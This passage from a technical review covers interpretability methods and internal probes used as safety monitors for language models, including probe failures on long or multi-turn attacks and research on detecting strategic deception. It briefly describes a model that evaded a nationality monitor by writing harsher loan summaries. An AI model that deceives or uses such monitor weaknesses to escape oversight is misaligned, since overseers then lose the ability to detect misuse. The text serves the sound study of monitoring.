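But the formula describes the transcoder, and the model may work differently. In one study of addition, the transcoder used a separate latent for each sum, like a lookup table, which would hide any general method the model used. Anthropic researchers have joined transcoders across the layers of an 18-layer model to trace how it reaches an answer. About 39% of the influence they traced passed through parts of the computation that the latents did not capture, and the method took the model's attention patterns as given. In a related study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, they judged that such traces gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

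Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide up the weights instead of the activations. They split each weight matrix into a sum of pieces, each of which reads the activations along one direction and writes its result along another. For every token, a separate network estimates which pieces the model needs. The model's output must stay nearly the same when the other pieces are removed, wholly or partly, in any combination. During training, an adversary searches for the combinations that change the output most.

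This requirement discourages the splitting that SAEs are prone to. Suppose the model has one operation for all words beginning with S, and the method splits it into one copy per word. Only the copy for "short" would count as necessary on "short", but the adversary could leave all the other copies running too, which would make the output far too large. In a language model with 67 million parameters, the number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 as the number available rose eightfold, whereas the number of latents in use in the transcoders trained for comparison grew with the size of the dictionary.

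The requirement is only partly met. After 20 search steps, the adversary changed the model's predictions moderately (a divergence of 0.83, where 0 means no change). After 320 steps, the divergence was 40, even though the adversary had tampered only with pieces that were supposedly unnecessary. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, but they want more robustness than this and suspect that much more is achievable. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) reports that in larger models the pieces are uninterpretable and poorly suited to editing.

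Parameter decomposition fits the view that mixing features is a resource for computation, because a piece of the weights can span many units and no unit needs a single meaning. However, each piece is linear, while features combine in the nonlinear functions between the weight matrices, so researchers still have to work out how the pieces interact there.

### Separating signals across a population

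Neuroscientists have a method that keeps combinations in view without requiring any cell to specialise. Demixed principal component analysis starts by dividing each cell's average response into a part for each variable and a part for their combination. Take a cell that responds to coloured shapes:

| Stimulus | Response | Overall average | Shape | Colour | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red triangle | 1 | 3.5 | −2 | −1.5 | 1 |
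| Red circle | 3 | 3.5 | 2 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Blue triangle | 2 | 3.5 | −2 | 1.5 | −1 |
| Blue circle | 8 | 3.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

The last four columns add up to the response. For each of these parts, the method finds a few weighted sums of the whole population's activity that reproduce it as closely as possible. Individual cells still respond to a mixture of shape and colour, but the weighted sums give separate signals for shape, colour and their combination. Ordinary principal component analysis instead finds the axes along which activity varies most, whatever the cause.

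This is the aim that the neuroscientists' resource view supports most directly. If nonlinear mixing is useful, a method should measure the combination, because leaving it out would discard what makes the mixing useful. Klindt and colleagues found directions in both artificial and biological networks that were easier to interpret than single neurons, which offers some support for working with populations of neurons.

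Makelov and colleagues applied the additive half of this idea to GPT-2 small. For each known attribute of a sentence, they took the average activation when the attribute had a given value and subtracted the overall average. Adding up these differences rebuilt the model's activations well enough to preserve its behaviour on their task, and removing them destroyed that behaviour. Combinations of attributes therefore seem to have mattered little for this task, but they could matter more for a task like matching or XOR.

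The method needs data covering every combination of the variables, and ten variables already produce 1,023 parts besides the average. Researchers also have to choose the variables in advance. They could use the method to find out whether a model's signal for lying changes when the speaker is a fictional character, but only if they had thought to vary both whether the speaker is lying and whether the speaker is fictional.

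## What can a probe learn from a mixed representation?

A probe can learn any property that a weighted sum of a layer's activations separates in its training examples, even if the individual units are polysemantic. But other active features can distort the probe's reading, the model may not use the information the probe finds, and a weighted sum that works on the training examples may fail on other inputs.

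### Reading around an overlap

A probe can point in a different direction from the feature it detects. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes the direction in which a layer writes a feature from the direction in which a probe reads it.

Suppose a layer with two units represents "French" along (1, 0) and "mentions a dog" along (0.6, 0.8). A probe with weights (1, 0) outputs 1 on a French text, but it also outputs 0.6 on an English text about a dog. A probe with weights (1, −0.75) still outputs 1 on the French text, and it outputs 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 on the English one. The second probe therefore detects French without interference from the dog feature, even though the two features overlap.

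The probe can cancel every overlap like this only if its direction is at right angles to the directions of all the other features but not to that of the feature it is meant to detect. No such direction exists if the other features' directions span the whole layer, as they usually do in superposition.

### Five features in a plane

For example, Elhage and colleagues' toy network arranged five features as a pentagon, labelled here A to E in order, with 72 degrees between neighbours. B and E are A's neighbours, and each overlaps with A by cos 72° = 0.31. C and D are 144 degrees away from A, and each overlaps with it by −0.81. A probe for A measures activation along A's direction and raises an alarm when the result is above 0.5.

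| Features active at strength 1 | Reading for A | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | correct alarm |
| B | 0.31 | correctly silent |
| B and E | 0.62 | false alarm |
| A and C | 0.19 | missed |

Lowering the threshold below 0.19 would catch A with C, but the probe would then raise an alarm whenever B was active alone. Choosing another direction doesn't help either. The vector for B with E is a weighted average of the vectors for A alone (weight 0.528), A with C (0.236) and A with D (0.236). A linear probe's reading for B with E is therefore the same weighted average of its readings for those three inputs, so any linear probe that raises an alarm for all three also raises one for B with E.

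The layer holds enough information to avoid these mistakes if at most two features are active, always at strength 1. There are then 16 possible inputs, and each produces a different vector, so a decoder that picked the nearest of the 16 vectors would always be right. If strengths can vary, though, A alone at strength 0.62 produces the same vector as B and E together, and no decoder can distinguish the two inputs.

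### How wide a layer does a probe need?

Language model layers have thousands of dimensions, so features can overlap much less than in the pentagon, but many more features are active at once. Garg and colleagues asked how wide a layer must be for one linear map to read all of its m features accurately whenever at most k are active.

If no two directions overlap by more than μ and no strength exceeds 1, the interference in any reading is at most kμ, so keeping it below an error ε requires overlaps below ε/k. Random directions achieve this once the width is of order (log m)/μ², or k² log m / ε². Garg and colleagues proved that no choice of directions does much better, because the width must be at least of order (k²/log k) · log(m/k). The same limit applies when the probes only have to detect whether each feature is present, and passing a probe's output through a ReLU doesn't remove it.

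Sparse decoding needs much less width than computing a separate weighted sum for each feature. It searches for the few features whose directions add up to the observed vector. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, shows that a width of order k log(m/k) is enough when k of the m features are active.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many dimensions are needed for a million features with 100 active at once. The formulas give about 920 for sparse decoding and 20,000 for linear reading, while a typical layer has 4,096. These figures leave out constant factors, which can be large. With them included, the random construction needs about 2.2 million dimensions to guarantee errors below 0.5, which is more than one dimension per feature.

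That guarantee covers every possible combination of active features, including the rare ones in which all the overlaps shift a reading in the same direction. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proved that a width of order k log m is enough for linear reading of a typical combination, so the required width grows in proportion to k instead of k².

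A monitor that looks for a single property has an easier task still. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/64. If 100 other features are active at strength 1, their overlaps add up to interference with a standard deviation of about 10/64, or 0.16. This interference exceeds 0.5 on roughly one input in 1,500, so a single probe would seldom be wrong, although someone reading all million features would see about 700 false readings per input. This estimate assumes that the directions are random, the active features are unrelated, and nobody is choosing inputs to cause interference.

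Normalisation also causes a problem for a fixed threshold. Many models rescale a layer's vector to a standard length before using it. Vompa points out that this doesn't change the ratio of signal to interference, but makes each reading smaller when more features are active. If the features are nearly at right angles, going from 25 active features to 100 doubles the length of the original vector and so halves every reading after rescaling. A threshold chosen on simple texts could therefore be too high for complicated ones.

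### When a probe finds nothing

A failed probe does not prove that a feature is absent. Prieto and colleagues use the term "non-linear superposition" for features that some decoder can recover but no linear decoder can.

How well a probe appears to work also depends on how researchers score it. In the earlier example with two features sharing one dimension, the activation is f₁ − f₂. Shi and colleagues show that the best linear estimate of f₁ leaves half its variance unexplained, however rare the features are. An alarm set at 0.5 would still detect f₁ every time it appeared without f₂. The linear estimate scores badly because it must estimate f₁'s strength on every input, including those where only f₂ is active.

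If a linear probe cannot read a feature, the model's next layer probably cannot use it in one step either. Elhage and colleagues note that a layer in their toy model has only a weighted sum and a simple nonlinear function, whereas compressed-sensing algorithms can perform any computation. But a model has many layers, and Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out a form of sparse decoding step by step. A model could therefore in principle use features that no linear probe can read at a given layer, though the proof doesn't show that trained models do this.

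### Readable but unused

A successful probe is only weak evidence that the model uses what the probe reads, partly because the probe reads so many dimensions. In experiments discussed under the forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, probes had 2,400 training statements and read a layer of Llama-2-13B with 5,120 dimensions. A linear probe with more weights than training examples can usually fit any labelling of them, including a random one, so its accuracy on the training set means very little.

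Testing on new statements is better, but results from small datasets can still be misleading. Some of the probes in these experiments scored below 50% on a yes-or-no question, probably because a fixed set of statements was randomly split into training and test sets. If most of the training statements that mentioned India happened to be true, most of those left for the test would be false, and a probe that had learned to associate India with truth would do worse than guessing.

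Even a good score on new data may come from information that the layer carries by accident. According to the post, linear probes could detect the XOR of unrelated features, although the model had no obvious use for the combination. One commenter suggested that the model represents feature A slightly differently when feature B is present, because the same components carry both. Any consistent difference would act like a weak version of the product signal in the mouse example, and a probe could amplify it. Hänni and colleagues proved that even a wide layer with random weights makes combinations readable.

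When another commenter tried a similar experiment on a different model, probes detected each feature with over 90% accuracy but reached at most 75% for the XOR. If all four combinations of the two features are equally common, a probe can score 75% without any XOR signal by detecting whether at least one feature is present, which matches the XOR in three of the four cases.

Researchers use control tasks to find out how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. In Hewitt and Liang's 2019 version, they give each word an arbitrary label, such as 0 for "river" and 1 for "table", and train the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Because the labels are arbitrary, the probe can succeed only by memorising which label belongs to which word. If a probe for nouns is 95% accurate, memorising could explain most of that result when the control is 90% accurate, but not when the control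 is close to chance.

A second control is to train the probe on a network that has learned nothing. The XOR post uses Llama-2-13B with its weights shuffled. If the probe does equally well there, it is detecting something that the model's training did not create.

Neither control shows whether the model uses the information. A monitor could work even if the model doesn't use it, since the monitor needs only a signal that reliably accompanies the behaviour. But if the model doesn't depend on the signal, further training creates no pressure to preserve it, and the probe may stop working after an update.

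### Changing what the probe reads

To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. Successful prediction supports only the lowest two, which are that the information is present and that a given kind of decoder can recover it.

Gurnee and colleagues found single units in Pythia language models that detected French text. Removing one such unit raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion, so the larger model barely depended on its French-detecting unit.

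Intervening on a probe's direction can change features other than the one the probe detects. In the two-unit example, a French text that doesn't mention a dog has the vector (1, 0). A natural test would be to remove the part of this vector that lies along the probe's weights, (1, −0.75). This leaves (0.36, 0.48), which is the vector of an English text that mentions a dog at strength 0.6. The test would have removed the French feature and added the dog feature, and either change could alter the model's behaviour.

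Subtracting the feature's own direction, multiplied by the probe's reading, avoids this and here leaves (0, 0). Researchers can estimate that direction by comparing average activations on French and non-French texts that are otherwise alike. Garg and colleagues constructed codes in which a probe reads a feature accurately even though the probe's direction is almost at right angles to the feature's. Any large enough change may disrupt a model, so a useful comparison is to remove a random direction that changes the vector's length by a similar amount.

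### Trained in one context

Neuroscience also suggests that a readout may detect a variable perfectly in its training context but fail in another, as in the earlier example of red and blue shapes.

Wójcik and colleagues illustrated this with simulated populations of cells. When cells mixed colour, shape and their XOR at random, linear readouts could detect all three, but none of the readouts transferred to new conditions better than chance. When cells signalled only the XOR, a readout of the XOR transferred perfectly, while readouts of colour and shape did worse than chance. For example, if the XOR signal is on for blue squares and off for green squares, a colour readout trained only on squares learns to classify "on" as blue. Among diamonds, the signal is on for green and off for blue, so the readout misclassifies every diamond.

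The author of the XOR post raised the same concern about language models. Suppose researchers train a probe for truth using only statements about geography. Let a be 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let b be 1 for geography and −1 for other subjects. Suppose the layer's vector is

a·w₁ + b·w₂ + s·ab·w₃,

where the three directions have length one and are at right angles, and s is the strength of the combined signal. In the training data b is always 1, so true and false statements differ along w₁ + s·w₃. If the probe learns this direction and subtracts the constant contribution from b, its reading is a(1 + s²) on geography and a(1 − s²) on everything else.

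| Strength of combined signal (s) | True statement about geography | True statement about another subject |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 1.81 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 3.25 | −1.25 |

False statements give the same readings with the opposite sign. A stronger combined signal makes the probe look better on geography but perform worse elsewhere. Outside geography, the probe can't separate true statements from false ones at s = 1, and it gets every statement wrong when s is above 1. Tests on new statements about geography would not reveal these failures.

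Broader training data solve the problem in this example. If half of the true statements and half of the false ones are about geography, the combined signal averages out and the probe learns w₁. But the post's author pointed out that researchers would then need data that varied in every feature the model represents linearly. One respondent argued that combined signals are usually much weaker than basic features, which would explain why probes often do transfer. The algebra supports this, since a combined signal with s = 0.2 does almost no harm.

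Researchers have not measured how strong these combined signals are for properties such as deception. The claim that nonlinear mixing will make safety probes fail in new contexts is therefore an inference from neuroscience, supported by simple algebra, and has not yet been established in language models.

Some evidence also suggests that language models can avoid the problem. In Llama and Qwen models performing their rule-switching task, Zeng and Wang found transferable representations mainly in the middle and higher layers, while the lower layers encoded which nonsense word the model had just seen. Training the models on sequences from the task, without rewarding any particular geometry, improved the transfer score by about 13%. Whether a probe transfers may therefore depend on the layer it reads and on what the model has learned. But the study's variable was the current set of rules in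 an artificial game, which may be easier to separate from its context than dishonesty is.

### New combinations of familiar features

A probe can fail to transfer even when a layer mixes features only linearly. Suppose the training data for the pentagon's probe contain each feature alone, plus A with B and A with E. The reading is at least 1 whenever A is present and at most 0.31 whenever it is absent, so the probe is perfect on new examples of the same kinds. But it misses A when A appears with C, and it falsely detects A when B appears with E.

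Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran a larger version of this test on artificial data. They generated between 50 and 10,000 features, with only a few active at a time, and compressed them into fewer dimensions. The task was to tell whether the strength of one feature exceeded 0.5. They tested on combinations of features that they had left out of the training data. For example, feature 1 might appear only with feature 2 during training and only with feature 3 in the test. A probe could then do well in training by relying partly on feature 2.

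| Method | Accuracy on withheld combinations |
|---|---|
| Sparse decoding with the true directions | about 97% at every size |
| Sparse decoding with learned directions, up to 500 features | 92% |
| Linear probe on the activations, up to 500 features | 83% |

SAE latents had no consistent advantage over the raw activations. Results with the true directions were nearly perfect, so the compressed vectors still contained the necessary information. However, sparse decoding with learned directions fell behind the linear probe when there were many more features, because the method could no longer learn the directions well. With 5,000 features, the cosine similarity between the learned and true directions was only about 0.25.

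This difficulty limits how much the theory can help in practice because, as *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) notes, compressed sensing assumes the directions are known.

Improving an SAE's encoder may not be enough, because its dictionary can also be inaccurate. Vompa suggests that the single-step encoder shares the limits of linear reading, and proposes an SAE that refines its estimates over several steps. But when Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept an SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with a full search for each input, the results hardly improved, because the dictionary's directions were too inaccurate. More training data did not fix this, although the other method needed only about 1,000 examples to recover 100 features in 47 dimensions almost perfectly.

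On real language models, the differences were small. Averaged over eight text-classification tasks on Gemma-2-2B, sparse decoding with learned directions was 95.8% accurate, linear probes 95.6% and SAE latents 94.6%. The training and test sets contained the same kinds of text, so these results don't show how any of the methods would handle new combinations of concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues say that no public natural-language benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts from training. To create a simple benchmark of this kind for a lie detector, researchers could train the probe on true and false statements in English and true statements in French, then test it on false statements in French.

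## How well do internal probes monitor language models?

Internal probes can detect many named concepts about as well as a language model that reads the same text, using only a tiny fraction of the computing power. They also usually detect concepts better than SAE latents do. But they make too many mistakes to be used alone, so Anthropic, for example, uses a probe to select exchanges for a slower, more accurate monitor to examine. Researchers lack the trustworthy examples of deception needed to measure how well probes detect it.

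### Comparing probes with SAE latents

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared ways of detecting 500 concepts in two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from published descriptions of SAE latents, and GPT-4o-mini wrote texts expressing each one. Each trained method had 144 labelled examples per concept. Some test texts used a related word in a different sense, to catch methods that only recognised the word.

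The score was AUROC, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen text with the concept above a randomly chosen text without it. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Language model asked to judge the text | 0.929 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 |
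| Classifier that counts words | 0.914 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 |

Choosing the latent by labelled examples rather than by its description closed about nine-tenths of the gap between SAEs and probes. Misleading descriptions therefore explain most of the SAEs' poor result, and a latent's description is a weak basis for a monitor. The word-counting classifier did nearly as well as the probe, which suggests that most of these concepts were easy to spot from vocabulary alone.

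Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes built on SAE latents with ordinary linear probes in four conditions where SAEs might have an advantage. They expected a few meaningful latents to protect against overfitting when the training data were poor. Using 113 yes-or-no tasks, mostly with Gemma-2-9B, they cut the data to as few as two examples, made one answer up to 19 times as common as the other, or flipped up to half of the labels. For eight tasks, they also changed the kind of text between training and testing. On average, the SAE probes did worse in all four conditions.

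One of these failures occurred because a latent represented the English phrase "living room" rather than the concept of a living room. The latent scored 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French. When the researchers tried translations of the phrase into 15 languages, the latent responded most to the English phrase and not at all to the French one.

In a 2025 research update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested probes for harmful intent in Gemma 2 9B. Some of the harmful requests came with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The final test used new datasets and two jailbreaks absent from the training data. It also included dangerous-sounding requests that the researchers had made harmless, for example by asking only for synonyms of the key words. A linear probe scored 0.999 on this test. Probes that used several SAE latents did almost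 as well as the linear probe on familiar data but transferred less well to new data.

The SAE seems to have discarded some of the relevant information. When the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations instead of the originals, AUROC fell by about 0.002 on familiar data and by 0.04 to 0.05 on the final test.

The ordinary probes in these three studies use the layer's mixed activations directly. When researchers can name and label a concept, separating the features first has so far usually made detection worse.

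### Finding concepts nobody has labelled

SAEs may still help before anyone has decided what to monitor, because they can suggest concepts without labelled examples. Shi and colleagues describe a study of Claude 3 Sonnet that found latents apparently related to deception, power-seeking and vulnerabilities in code. Fixing some of these latents at chosen values changed the model's output in the expected way. But the researchers selected successful examples and did not measure how reliably the latents detected these concepts.

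An SAE can also miss the concept that matters, as Korznikov and colleagues found with artificial data. Even a latent with the right direction can be useless as a detector. In a test by Bal (2026), cited by Shi and colleagues, some latents matched a known feature's direction but never activated when the feature was present. A safer procedure would be to use an SAE to find a candidate concept, then collect labelled examples and train a probe.

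SAEs can help find flaws in those examples. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues noticed that a latent for question marks separated their harmless requests from the harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed such cues before training, so the linear probe's excellent score depends partly on what they learned from the SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues used a latent to find that the AI-written texts in one dataset were more likely than the human ones to end in a full stop. They could also find this flaw without an SAE, by running a linear probe over a large collection of text and checking where its readings were highest.

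Another dataset, of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical, had faulty labels. The majority classification by three language models differed from 25% of the dataset's labels. On the sentences with disputed labels, a single SAE latent for ungrammatical text matched the language models' classification more often than a trained linear probe did. The probe had probably learned some of the labellers' mistakes, whereas the SAE had learned its latents without using the labels.

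### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations, such as requests for medical advice, in which a model's answer could have serious consequences (*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*). The probes used activations from one layer of Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations, and the six test datasets included medical notes, conversations about mental health and requests to use software tools.

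The best probes for detecting high-stakes conversations had a mean AUROC above 0.91, comparable to medium-sized language models that used about a million times as much computation. But at a threshold where only 1% of low-stakes conversations raised an alarm, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, while the best language model caught 55%.

Suppose 1,000 out of a million conversations are high-stakes. At that threshold, the probe would catch 430 of them and raise 9,990 false alarms, so only about 4% of its alarms would be correct. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that such a probe should not act alone if false alarms directly affect users, though it could select conversations for closer inspection.

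The probe made mistakes on some hand-written examples. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but not when the researchers removed the word "emergency". It could also miss harmful requests phrased in ethical language, such as "responsible money laundering".

Interference could explain the first mistake if the direction for "emergency" overlaps with what the probe reads. The training data could also explain it if most conversations about emergencies were high-stakes. The researchers had filtered out examples that a word-counting classifier could label too easily, but some misleading cues remained. They did not test which explanation was right.

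To find out whether the training data or interference caused these mistakes, researchers could retrain the probe with harmless conversations about emergencies added, then test it on new ones. If the mistakes disappeared, the layer must already have contained a usable signal, and the original training data would be the cause. If a linear probe still failed but a nonlinear one succeeded, interference would be more likely.

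A change of context seems to have caused some of the errors. Adding just 32 labelled conversations from the setting where the probe would be used clearly improved its performance. Labels probably mattered too, since the probe did worse on datasets where human annotators agreed less often. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, and the researchers discarded conversations it rated as ambiguous. Real traffic includes such conversations, so the probe might do worse there than in these tests.

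### Long prompts in Gemini

The probe's score for a harmful request could also drop when a harmless one came with it, such as a request to plan a trip to Barcelona. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more severe version of this problem at Google DeepMind. Its probes used the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

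A probe produces a reading for every token, and a monitor has to combine these readings into one score. Suppose each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request has a reading of 10 and every other token has a reading of −1. In a 150-token prompt, the average is about 6.3. In a 900,000-token prompt, the average is almost exactly −1, and the monitor misses the request.

Taking the highest reading avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more common. If one harmless token in a million has a misleadingly high reading, a 1,000-token prompt will contain such a token about 0.1% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt will contain one 59% of the time.

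Kramár and colleagues trained the probes in the table on short prompts and tested them on both short and long ones. The long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens and consisted mostly of computer code.

| Monitor | False alarms: ordinary coding | False alarms: harmless security questions | False alarms: long prompts | Missed: short attacks | Missed: long attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average reading | 1.05% | 11.41% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
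| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.01% | 16.78% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.71% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.3% | 14.09% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% |

The selected probe passes the activations through a small neural network, takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

The failure on long attacks was due to the change in prompt length between training and testing, not to interference or bad labels. Another type of probe missed 87.88% of long attacks after training on short prompts, but 1.34% after training that included long ones. The activations must therefore have contained the information needed to detect the attacks. Training on long prompts took 22 times the resources, so the researchers looked for a better way to combine the readings.

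False alarms on harmless security questions are harder to explain. The selected probe had almost ten times as many of them as it had on ordinary coding requests. Interference from features for hacking could contribute, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, which does not rely on a probe reading one layer, had even more false alarms on these questions. Harmless security questions may be difficult to distinguish from harmful ones, or some of the labels may be wrong. Kramár and colleagues suspect labelling errors in their data but did not measure their effect.

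The selected probe also missed 26.25% of attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.51%. A ten-token window may be too short to capture an intention that emerges gradually, but the study did not test this.

A combined monitor had a lower overall error than either the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. It relied on the probe when the probe's score was very high or very low, and sent the remaining prompts, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings helped Google deploy probes against misuse in public versions of Gemini.

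### A two-stage monitor for Claude

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system at Anthropic, meant to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model writes. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

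In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Out of every 10,000 exchanges, about 550 went to the second stage and 5 were flagged, so the second stage cleared about 99% of the exchanges it received. Some of the five may have been real attempts at misuse, so at most 0.05% of traffic was flagged by mistake.

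Using a probe for the first stage cut computation to about an eighth of what an earlier two-stage system used. It also made the final decisions more accurate, because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes. In earlier tests on Claude Sonnet 4, the probe caught known attacks almost as well as the Haiku classifier but flagged more harmless scientific questions. Interference from features for chemistry or biology might explain this, or a shortage of harmless science in the training data, but Cunningham and colleagues tested neither explanation.

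They did find that smoothing the probe's readings during training helped. They averaged the readings over 16 neighbouring tokens so that one unusual token could not trigger an alarm. If interference varied independently from token to token, averaging would reduce its standard deviation to a quarter. The actual reduction is probably smaller, since neighbouring tokens tend to share a topic. It is unknown how much of the improvement came from reducing interference.

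### Why deception is harder to test

According to McKenzie and colleagues, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) showed that linear probes can reliably detect deception across diverse datasets. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, question whether such datasets contain the deception that matters most. They focus on strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something. Labelling an example as strategic deception requires knowing what the model believes and intends, not just whether its statement is false.

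A model may make a false statement out of trained habit, without intending to deceive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications, with rewards that favoured certain nationalities and a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically, which the monitor did not catch. It may have planned to conceal its reasons, or training may only have taught it to write harsher summaries for some nationalities. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could change what the model believes about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

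A probe trained on role-played lies might detect role-play rather than lying, like the earlier unit that detected pretence. Chat models usually act as honest assistants, so researchers, including Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, have often used fictional scenarios to encourage deception. A probe that detected role-play would still score well if all the test lies were role-played too. A fairer test would include honest statements in fictional settings and lies outside them, though such lies are hard to obtain.

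A prompt can also change what a model believes, so a model that gives contradictory answers in two conversations may be lying in one of them, or it may believe each answer when it gives it.

In all three cases the labels are uncertain, so a better probe would not solve the problem. Researchers could look for lies instead of strategic deception, or take labels from the model's written reasoning. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda think such approaches are useful but insufficient. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) proposes building separate detectors for particular kinds of deception.

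### Checks before relying on a probe

Developers should test a probe on kinds of input that were absent from its training data, such as another language, much longer prompts or a different style of conversation. They should also set the alarm threshold before seeing the results. Kramár and colleagues kept long prompts out of both training and threshold-setting, so their test revealed a failure that ordinary test data would not have shown.

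The tests should include harmless inputs that combine several concepts related to the target. A test of a cyberattack probe could use, for example, a French short story that describes a past break-in and includes some computer code. Each element alone might not reduce the probe's accuracy, but their interference could add up, as it did for two features in the pentagon. Wu and colleagues and Kramár and colleagues both tested related but harmless concepts, but neither study systematically varied which ones appeared together. It is therefore unknown how often such combinations cause false alarms in practice.

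Showing that a probe has a low false-alarm rate takes a lot of data. If a probe raises no alarms on n harmless conversations, one can be 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% would therefore take about 6,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms, and they would have to resemble real traffic. Evaluators should then measure how many attacks the probe catches at the same alarm threshold, because a probe with a high AUROC can still miss many attacks at that threshold.

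A causal test shows whether the model uses the signal that the probe detects. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the researchers added harmful intent to the questions, but rose to 93% when they suppressed a single latent associated with refusal. That latent evidently affected the model's answers.

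As in the earlier two-unit example, the probe's weights may be the wrong direction in which to change the model's activations. Wu and colleagues tried to make models express a concept by adding a direction to their activations, and scored the results from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. Adding the probe's weights scored 0.098, while adding the difference between average activations scored 0.239, although the two directions detected concepts almost equally well. So a weak result from adding the probe's weights does not show that the model ignores the concept.

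Developers should repeat all these tests whenever they retrain the model, since training can change the direction of a feature and the strength of its signal. The studies of deployed probes do not report how well an unchanged probe works after retraining. If developers keep the labelled examples, they can run the old probe on the new model's activations, compare it with a newly trained probe, and reset the threshold before deploying either.

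## Does mixing make a model easier to exploit?

Superposition makes small networks easier to exploit, but polysemantic units don't have this effect by themselves. When feature directions overlap, an attacker can choose an input that makes many small false signals add up to a large error. Researchers have demonstrated this in networks where they control the amount of overlap. The evidence from larger image classifiers is indirect and partly contradictory, and there is very little evidence from language models.

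### How small overlaps add up

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to cause an error. For example, changing a photograph's pixels too slightly for anyone to notice can make a classifier label a truck as a car.

On ordinary inputs, interference usually stays small because some overlaps raise a reading and others lower it, so they mostly cancel. In the earlier example of a layer with 4,096 dimensions, 100 unrelated features with overlaps of about 1/64 produced interference of about 0.16. If an input activated 100 features whose overlaps all had the same sign, the interference would total 100/64, or about 1.6, which is more than the reading of a real feature at strength 1.

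Overlap also magnifies small changes. Suppose all feature directions have length one, and someone changes the strengths of many features by small amounts whose squares add up to ρ². If they leave feature i alone, the largest change they can cause in its reading is

ρ √(1/Cᵢ − 1),

where Cᵢ is the feature's capacity, the fraction of a dimension it has to itself. This follows from the definition of capacity, since the squared overlaps between feature i and all the others add up to 1/Cᵢ − 1.

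| Features sharing a layer equally | Capacity of each | Largest false change |
|---|---|---|
| 20 in 20 dimensions | 1 | 0 |
| 40 in 20 dimensions | 0.5 | ρ |
| 100 in 20 dimensions | 0.2 | 2ρ |
| 1,000,000 in 4,096 dimensions | 0.004 | 15.6ρ |

In the last row, a total change of 0.05 could shift a reading by 0.78, although each feature would typically change by only 0.00005. The formula exaggerates the danger in a real model because it ignores ReLUs and biases that remove small false readings. It also assumes an attacker can set every feature separately, but in practice the attacker controls only the pixels or the text. On the other hand, a model has many layers, and false activations in one layer become inputs to the next.

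Rotating the feature directions doesn't change how vulnerable a model is, because their overlaps stay the same. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) proves for simple linear classifiers that two networks which differ only by a rotation have the same most damaging perturbations. A network with one feature per unit would therefore be as vulnerable as a rotated version whose units are all polysemantic.

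### Networks with known features

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea in their toy network, using perturbations of up to a tenth of the average input size. As the features became rarer and superposition formed, the network became more than three times as vulnerable.

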